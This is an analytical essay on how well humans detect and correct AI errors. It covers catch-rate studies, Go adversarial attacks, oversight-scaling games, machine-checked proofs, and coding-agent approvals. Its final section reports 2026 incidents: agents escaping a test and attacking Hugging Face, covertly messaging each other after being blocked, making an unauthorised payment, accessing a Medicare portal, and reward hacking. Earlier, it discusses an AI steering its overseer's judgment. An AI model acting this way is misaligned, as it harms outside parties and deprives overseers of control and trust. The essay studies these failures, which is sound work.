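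The wrong help came in three types. For a post inciting hatred against foreigners, a *near miss* was the law against inciting crime, and an *overbroad* error was the law against defaming religions. An *out-of-scope* error was an unrelated law, such as the one against forging data.

Near misses misled people most. The odds of choosing the right law were about ten times as high after an out-of-scope error as after a near miss, and almost three times as high after an overbroad error. Among people who saw a single suggestion, 87 percent chose the right law when the AI was right and 46 percent did when it was wrong. Combining the 46 percent figure with these odds ratios gives very rough estimates of 23 percent after a near miss, 45 percent after an overbroad error and 75 percent after an out-of-scope error, so out-of-scope errors did fairly little damage.

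Seeing arguments for and against several laws raised people's accuracy on the AI's errors from 46 to 74 percent. The arguments helped most with near misses, where people most needed help. When the AI was right, people who saw the arguments spent about half a minute longer on a report and were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without the arguments. That difference could be due to chance.

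These results support part of the argument about flagrant errors. A catch rate measured on near misses underestimates how often people would catch blatant ones, so sceptics shouldn't apply it to an AI that has started poisoning people. But the volunteers knew they had a judgment to make, and the interface showed them each post. The Detroit police failed to make a comparison that was just as easy.

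### Which errors a superhuman system would make

A system more skilled than any expert can still blunder in ways an amateur could see. This has happened in the board game Go, in which players try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs have been stronger than any human for years. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in one of them, KataGo. Their attacker eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it played too badly to beat ordinary amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to react until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

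KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the use of a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the same encirclement.

A human player can see such an encirclement coming. If Pelrine had been overseeing KataGo, able to stop its bad moves, he could have saved games that it lost, although it normally plays far better than he does. This is good evidence that weak overseers can sometimes correct a much stronger system. However, people learned about the blind spot because researchers had built a program to search for it. An overseer who had watched only ordinary games might never have known what to look for.

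Go also illustrates the opposite problem. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but the move was excellent and AlphaGo won the game. An overseer told to stop only obvious blunders might well have stopped it. The more a system's skill exceeds its overseers', the more often its good ideas will look like obvious errors, so f will not stay near zero if people judge actions by how strange they look. People make this mistake less often if they judge by effects, because a poisoned follower is hard to confuse with a brilliant idea, but they then have to wait for the effects to appear.

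There are also reasons to expect subtle errors. Developers repair the faults they can see, so the faults left at release will tend to be ones they can't see. Training that rewards an AI for human approval may make its errors harder for people to notice.

An AI may also do harm without any single act that looks wrong. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, a LessWrong essay, describes a system that follows all of a leader's orders but selects what the leader learns before giving them. Observers see the system obeying the leader, so it appears to work as designed. The leader could stop it at any time but never sees a reason to. The essay compares the system to recommendation algorithms, which serve users' preferences while shaping them.

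Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice in individual cases. Suppose the drug company's AI develops a compound that raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, and 100,000 people take it. The compound causes 200 extra heart attacks a year, but a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would expect 0.6 heart attacks a year among them instead of 0.5, and could not notice the difference. The Allegheny fault was similar because most of the wrong scores looked ordinary. Someone would have to compare many cases to find either problem.

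A superhuman system could plausibly make both obvious and subtle errors. The messiah argument gives a good reason to keep the power to stop such a system, because some of its errors may well be obvious. But the argument does not show that most of the danger comes from obvious errors, and the writer who introduced the messiah thought that much of it comes from subtle ones.

### Fifty chances to notice

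A defender of correction rights can reply that even subtle harm leaves many traces, and that overseers need to notice only one. Suppose a harmful programme produces 50 signs of trouble, and the operators have a 5 percent chance of noticing each. If the signs are independent, meaning that missing one makes it no more likely that they miss the next, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

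A reviewer with a 5 percent chance of catching each sign has a 92 percent chance of catching the programme. On this reasoning, studies that test people on one output at a time could greatly underestimate how well those people would oversee a system that runs for months.

The result depends almost entirely on whether the signs are noticed independently. If the operators miss all 50 signs for the same reason, their chance of noticing any stays near 5 percent, the same as with one sign. This could happen at the drug company if every sign reaches the operators through summaries that the AI writes, or if every sign takes the same knowledge of chemistry to understand. In an intermediate case, the signs come from five independent sources, and the operators either see or miss everything from a given source. The chance is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

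Adding reviewers who all read the same summaries therefore helps much less than it seems to. The Allegheny workers did well partly because the caller and the county's records gave them information that did not pass through the faulty program. In Detroit, the match and the contractor's identification both came from one video, although they looked like two separate pieces of evidence.

Repeated chances to notice trouble also increase the risk of a false alarm. If a sound programme produces 50 harmless oddities, and the operators have an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for a sign of trouble, they will raise at least one false alarm in about 39 percent of sound programmes. Unless they can investigate an alarm without halting all the work, the gain in h would come with a large rise in f.

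### Errors that show too late

A flagrant error may not show until its damage is done, and assuming otherwise is the most serious mistake in arguing from flagrant errors. In the formula, L covers only the loss that stopping can still prevent. If the messiah poisons a few followers first, the others can save themselves, but if he poisons everyone at dinner, the error is at least as flagrant and L is zero because no one is left to save.

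Suppose the harmful programme with 50 independent signs produces one sign and does 2 units of damage a day for 50 days. The operators have an even chance of noticing something by about day 14, when the programme has done 28 units of damage and they can still prevent the other 72. Now suppose it does all 100 units in the first ten days while producing signs at the same rate. They have only a 40 percent chance of noticing in that time. They still have a 92 percent chance of noticing eventually, but much of that chance falls after day ten, when it is too late to prevent any of the damage.

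People make this mistake when they describe an error as it looked afterwards. The Detroit match became "clearly wrong" once Williams was sitting in front of the detectives, after police had already arrested him. Writers who say that "anyone would notice" a catastrophe usually mean once it had happened. We can check such a claim by asking when the first sign would have reached someone with the power to act, and how much of the harm that person could still have prevented.

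Overseers can arrange for errors to show earlier. The messiah argument works because the messiah poisons a few people before he poisons the rest. A company can impose that order on an AI by making it act on a small scale first and wait before any irreversible step. Drug developers do this when they give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers before offering it to the public. A trial of that size would probably expose a fast-acting poison, but it would not reveal a rise in heart attacks from 1.0 to 1.2 percent.

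## How a wider capability gap affects detection

Few of the systems studied so far were much better at their task than the people overseeing them. A superhuman AI would be, so its overseers might catch an even smaller share of its errors. They may be unable to tell which outputs to doubt, lose skills they once had, or stop looking closely because errors have become rare. But people can often check work they could not have produced.

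### When the AI is the better judge

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

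The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. Where people outperformed the AI, the human-AI team beat both by an average of 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the team fell 0.54 below the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a human in the loop does. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

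In one set of experiments, people did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

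A team's lead over its AI is p·h − (1 − p)·f, where p is the AI's error rate (27 percent here), h is the catch rate, or the share of those errors that people correct, and f is the share of the AI's right answers that they spoil. The team classifying birds led by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, even if they spoiled none of its right answers. The hotel figures fit almost any catch rate. People could have caught no errors and spoiled about 5 percent of the right answers, or caught half the errors and spoiled about 24 percent.

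A team can also fall behind its AI without getting worse at detection. If people with the same rates as the teachers who checked video ratings (h = 0.44, f = 0.10) made the final decisions, they would raise the accuracy of a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time by about 6 points. They would lower the accuracy of a system that was wrong 5 percent of the time by about 7 points, because they would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. Part of the pattern in the 106 experiments could therefore appear even if people caught the same share of errors in all of them. The bird and hotel tasks are better evidence that skill matters, because the AI's error rate was the same in both.

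The average loss may also be out of date. Recchia and colleagues point out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, though any advantage people have from knowing things the models don't will shrink as models improve.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial plants. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The controller decides faster than a person can, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgment was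 not good enough, the operator's judgment of what is acceptable is not reliable either.

The drug company's operators face this task when they read the forty-page justification. But her argument applies best to checking individual decisions. An operator who can't check a controller's calculations can still see that a tank is overflowing.

Even that kind of sign may come late. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, for example, the controller may keep the pressure normal by pumping harder until the pump reaches its limit. She recommended that engineers design automatic systems to fail obviously. She also argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. A company that took this advice with a superhuman AI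 would give up some of the AI's advantage so that its overseers could still check the AI's decisions.

### Overseers who lose practice

The gap can also widen because the overseers lose skill. Bainbridge noted that an experienced plant operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when it fails.

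Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The same could happen in Allegheny County, where many call workers had learned the job before the program existed.

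The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, extends the argument to office work. It describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may lose the ability to sense that something important is missing. The piece recommends regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It shows that AI has overtaken experts on some tests but cites no measurement of experts losing skill as a result. The effect is plausible, but its size in office work is uncertain.

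Practice can only restore skills that people once had. It might keep the drug company's chemists able to read a toxicity report, but it won't teach them chemistry that no human has mastered.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how using AI to do AI research could make oversight easier as well as harder. Researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors, and the AI may produce more work than they can review. But researchers may also have more time for oversight. AI systems leave fuller records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues found little data on how often human reviewers miss AI errors, and they suggest that companies re-examine past work to find out.

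### Misses when errors are rare

A more capable system usually makes fewer errors, and people look less carefully for something they rarely find. Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Operators also monitor a controller badly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Companies have tried to keep operators attentive by having them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

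Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day. If the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, she sees about ten errors a day and soon learns what they look like. If it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, she sees about one every ten days, and her careful checks in between find nothing. Experiments rarely reproduce such a low error rate because researchers need many errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. The catch rates they report are therefore probably too high for a system that is rarely wrong.

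A lower catch rate doesn't have to mean more harm. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate, h, falls from 0.44 to 0.22 as the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The number of errors she misses drops from 56 per thousand outputs to fewer than one. Missed errors would do more total harm only if each did over 70 times as much damage as before. That could happen if the company trusts the better system with much bigger decisions.

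A lower catch rate makes the reviewer harder to justify. With f still at 0.10, halving the catch rate h doubles the break-even ratio at the lower error rate, from about 227 to about 454.

Alarms can monitor for some faults, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Companies could also create extra errors to keep people alert, but Bainbridge advised against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In an experiment she cites, operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. She preferred practice on a simulator, although it can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, which is hard to justify to managers who have never seen those systems fail.

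### An AI that changes its overseer's judgment

The AI can also make its errors harder to find. Training that rewards human approval can encourage this because it penalises only the errors that evaluators notice.

Armstrong worries about an AI that shapes the standards its overseer uses. In another version of his story about the billionaire and the valet, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, health, or the suffering of animals, any of which would fit those ideas. The billionaire would then judge the valet's recommendations by standards he learned from the valet. Armstrong doubts that forbidding methods such as threats and lies would solve this, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation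 would not need them.

Christiano replied that it doesn't matter how pleasant the conversation is, because he could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it answered that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it not to influence him in that way, and a corrigible AI would stop. If it gave a misleading answer, he would ask related questions and probably notice an inconsistency, unless the AI had constructed an elaborate set of consistent lies. Christiano thought a series of such tests could distinguish an AI that cooperates from one that works to undermine its overseers' understanding.

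Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead people too. If asked about its aims, the valet could truthfully reply that it wants to help the billionaire write his will as well as he can. In the same exchange, Wei Dai worried that small errors in the AI's understanding of how a user wants his values to develop could compound. A corrigible AI defers to the current user, whose values it may already have changed. Christiano agreed that corrigibility does not solve this problem but considered the problem a lower priority.

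Christiano's test has an advantage for weak overseers because it doesn't require them to understand the AI's work. The drug company's operators could ask several copies of the AI why it cancelled the experiments and compare the answers without following the chemistry. But they would have to notice any inconsistency, and a more capable AI could presumably lie more consistently. The test also doesn't help in Wei Dai's case, where the AI is honestly mistaken. Neither Armstrong nor Christiano offered experimental evidence, so their exchange shows one way detection could fail but not how often it would.

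### Modelling the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how success depends on the gap. They had language models play games in which one model acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat its oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results from the difference between two ratings. The overseer wins with probability

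P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time. At a gap of 400, the overseer wins once in eleven games, or 9.1 percent of the time, and at 800 about 1 percent of the time.

Each model also has a general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers. A model that leads by 400 points in general may lead by more in one game and by less in another. The researchers therefore estimated how ability in each role rises with general ability for each game.

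At a general gap of 400, the estimated overall success rates were 9.4 percent in a simulated escape attempt, 10.0 percent in a search for faults planted in code, 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit, and 51.7 percent in debate. The debate result is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

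These estimates come from lines fitted to the results of simple games. The overseers were AI models, and the researchers instructed the opponents to act as adversaries. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well people with good tools would do against an AI that isn't trying to deceive them. A single win rate also leaves out f, so it doesn't show how often the overseer would stop a harmless system.

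Engels and colleagues used the same model to study a chain of overseers. A trusted AI checks one that is slightly more capable. If the check succeeds, the more capable AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on until the chain reaches the target. Each step is easier than overseeing the target directly, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the target is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the task, meaning how many points ahead it would be against an equally capable opponent. In a chain of n equal steps, each overseer faces a gap of 400/n − A, so

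P(chain) = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

| Overseer's advantage (A) | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |

With no advantage, splitting the gap of 400 into two steps of 200 raises the chance of success at each step from 9.1 to 24.0 percent, but the chance that both succeed is only about 5.8 percent (0.24 × 0.24). If the advantage cancels the full gap of 400, each of two steps succeeds about 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 57.7 percent of the time. With three steps, each is more likely to succeed, but the chance that all three do is lower than the chance that both of two do.

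The overseer's advantage, A, matters far more here than the length of the chain. Two steps add less than 8 points even in the best row, while raising A from 0 to 400 lifts a single step from 9.1 to 50 percent. A company proposing such a chain would therefore need to show that its overseers have an advantage at the task.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between them could make the errors larger or smaller. An overseer may do worse than expected from its rating if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks, and Shi and colleagues found that models from competing companies often get the same items wrong.

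### When checking is easier than producing

Overseers have an advantage when checking work takes less skill than producing it. Most people would need a long search to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051. But if an AI suggests 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can check the answer, however much better the AI is at mathematics.

Mathematical proofs provide a much larger example. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer tests whether each step follows logically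 from the earlier ones, and rejects the proof if a step does not. This requires no mathematical insight, and the rules are the same for a student's proof as for a superhuman AI's.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's release had a proof in Lean, and that OpenAI admitted some of the others could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be right or repairable, but he expected some of the proofs that had not been checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

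OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 more. This shows that people can find errors in a very capable AI's work, but not what share they find, because nobody knows how many errors remain.

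OpenAI's system produced some proofs that a computer could check, but mathematicians had to follow its other arguments themselves. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven of them relevant, and that only one had a proof in Lean.

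### What a machine check leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that this statement is the one people care about or that it matches the accompanying paper.

OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and that formalising and verifying the proof took another 17. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the computer-checked Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, a reader who trusted the written argument because the code had passed would be relying on an argument that the computer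 never checked.

A dispute over another OpenAI proof is about the statement it proves. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and said that this was part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official prize description excludes unless further properties are also proved. The post cites press coverage in which the physicists who assessed the proof endorse the result. A later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists assessed this result mainly by comparing the Lean statements with the claims in ordinary language.

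When Lean verifies a proof, much of what people still have to check is whether the definitions describe the prize problem. This takes expertise, but much less than following 1,147 pages of argument. Someone who can read the definitions can do it without knowing how the AI found its proof.

A company can also refuse work that comes without verification. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model wrote a Lean proof for each of the ten results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that in October, too, OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. If overseers accepted only verified results, they would catch nearly all logical errors, but they would also reject every correct proof that nobody had yet put into Lean, which would raise f. In mathematics this loss is usually small, because overseers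 can accept a correct proof later.

The drug company can't protect itself this way, because nobody can state "this compound is safe for patients" in a form that a computer could prove. The operators can test the compound, but testing takes time and exposes people to risk. They can also check a critic's report of an error more easily than its report that there are none. If the critic reports that page 23 cites the wrong compound, they can look at that page, but no single page can confirm that all forty are free of errors.

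### Mistaking many gaps for one

A single number can't describe the capability gap. The World Economic Forum's piece reports that experts with PhDs correctly answer about 65 percent of the questions on GPQA, a difficult science test, while the best model's score rose from 39 percent in late 2023 to about 94 percent in 2026. These scores show a large gap in answering questions, but they don't show how often an expert with a laboratory and a week to work would catch one of the model's wrong answers.

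The capability gap also varies between tasks. KataGo plays Go far better than any person, yet an amateur can see an encirclement that it misses. Christiano suggested in his exchange with Armstrong that AI may be further ahead of people at tasks with quick feedback than at tasks with slow feedback. If so, an AI could be superhuman at designing molecules, which a laboratory can test within days, but much less capable of predicting their effects over twenty years. Its overseers might have a real chance of catching mistakes in its long-term predictions, although the slow feedback would make it hard to prove they were right.

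Sceptics and optimists both mistakenly discuss "the gap" without naming the task or saying whether the figure measures producing or checking. Sceptics take a system's score on a demanding test and conclude that nobody could oversee it. Optimists say that checking is easier than producing, as if what holds for a proof in Lean also held for a research programme.

The operators could instead go through the forty-page justification claim by claim:

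| Claim in the justification | What checking it takes | Does a more capable AI make it harder to check? |
|---|---|---|
| The doses add up correctly | A calculator | Hardly |
| A cited test used the same compound | Comparing two names | Hardly, if the operators can see the original record |
| The compound binds to its target | A laboratory test | Little, if the operators choose and run the test |
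| The compound does not slightly raise the risk of heart attacks | A very large trial | Little, but the answer comes late |
| The cancelled experiments would have taught nothing new | Understanding the chemistry | Yes |

Operators could refuse any irreversible step that depends on a claim they cannot recompute, look up or test. This rule would let them oversee parts of the programme without matching the AI's skill. It would also block some of the AI's best ideas, unless the AI could suggest tests that the operators understood.

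## What the AI agents of 2026 show

The drug company's operators are invented, but many people now have a similar job. They supervise AI agents that write code, analyse data or test computer security, often for hours at a time. In 2026 some of these agents did real damage that their developers had to notice and stop. Agents are not superhuman in general, so they are only a partial test of the inference. But unlike studies of risk scores, they can show whether people notice harm among thousands of actions and whether a system stops when ordered to.

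### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, but the high approval rate isn't proof of this, because most commands are safe.

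Planted errors provide better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. The test results fit this hypothesis, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

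Anthropic also ran an automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, fewer than the roughly 16 expected if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding a tester's approval to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify replacing permission requests with the classifier by default. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and the announcement gives no false override rate for the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

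Permission requests can still be useful even if users catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Since users refuse 3 percent of all requests, they can wrongly refuse at most about 3 percent of the safe ones. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, the requests prevent more harm than they cause when a dangerous command does more than about 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Wiping a customer database could easily be that harmful. This estimate is rough because it combines data from real users and paid testers.

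People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which tested whether they refuse actions that go beyond what an agent needs for its task. With a human in the loop, participants refused 59.7 percent of the overreaching actions they were shown. Participants who relied on permission rules they had written themselves refused only 33.2 percent, perhaps because they assumed the rules had already dealt with anything serious. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The gap between catch rates of 13.6 and 59.7 percent for much the same kind of request is a reason not to apply either figure to a superhuman AI.

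Mitchell and colleagues call the decline in attention *approval fatigue*. They worry that training later agents on tired users' approvals would reward confident summaries that nobody read closely, but they have no experiment to support this. OpenAI did find a similar problem with automated graders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training sometimes rewarded OpenAI's models for results they had obtained by unintended methods.

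Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine user judges a document, whereas an agent's overseer must authorise an action while keeping track of a whole plan. Neither side has yet followed the same overseers for long enough to settle whether people will adapt.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Other overseers check the finished work. Software developers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can read before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by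 AI.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. On these figures, reviewers together commented on at least 50 percent more pull requests than before, so the average reviewer commented on no fewer, but the number that got no human comment roughly quadrupled.

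The share of changes that the company later withdrew did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that this measure misses many defects. Someone has to notice a fault before the company can withdraw the change, so a steady rate could mean that the code was sound or that fewer people were looking for faults.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI software projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically a smaller share of those written with AI. The rate fell below 30 percent for pull requests from people who run fleets of agents. Part of the difference reflects who uses agents. Before agents were in use, people reviewed only about 50 percent of pull requests from the same kind of contributor, and the general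 gap between AI and non-AI work disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

Review can also fail when people do look. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

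Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher had a check for this that takes seconds and doesn't require redoing the analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show this. However, he also described an error that the check would miss. If an agent shifts every label by one video frame, the program runs and the plot looks plausible, but the labels describe the wrong moments.

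Reading through the agents' steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell when to press it. People who realize they have lost track can still press it, but the scientists in the fruit fly case had an answer that looked correct, so they had no reason to think they had lost track.

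### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Some left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

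OpenAI had warnings about its agents' behavior. Axios reports that around the end of May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July OpenAI removed the agents' ability to post messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that this did not fully work, and the agents were soon messaging each other again.

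Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. In its incident report, OpenAI dates its own alert to 19 July. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had collected, and it blocked the test from running that day.

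OpenAI has since set up a page for such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases, most from May or June, which OpenAI discovered or disclosed months later. In one, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. In another, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems before release.

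Some corrections came earlier. An agent escaped during training on 20 September, and five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). That same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

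| Case | Date of the act | Who noticed, and when | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Anthropic, which disclosed them on 30 July | Anthropic halted external hacking tests |
| Unauthorised messages in OpenAI's tests | From May | OpenAI staff, around the end of May; a monitoring tool, 27 June | OpenAI removed the ability to post in early July, with partial success |
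| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | Too late to stop the access |
| Payment from the wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, September | Too late to stop the payment |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Mainly 11–13 July | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Hugging Face ended the attack; OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July |
| Escape during OpenAI's training | 20 September | OpenAI, within five days | OpenAI announced a pause on 25 September |
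| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its limits | Before release | OpenAI, during internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

### Where the corrections broke

The same cases can be scored on the five links of a correction. A dash means the case provides no evidence about that link.

| Case | Noticing | Judging | Deciding | Acting | Complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | Probably late | Worked, once noticed | Worked | Too late for the breaches | — |
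| Unauthorised messages | Worked | Failed in June | Delayed until July | Worked | Partly failed |
| Medicare portal and wallet | Failed for weeks or months | — | — | Too late | — |
| Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI handled it | Late | Took a day | Worked | Too late for the attack | Worked, with one gap |
| Escape during training | Worked within days | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked, as far as anyone has reported |
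| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked | — |

The slowest step was usually noticing the problem. OpenAI took more than six weeks to learn of the Medicare access and more than nine to learn of the payment. But once it linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it blocked the test the same day.

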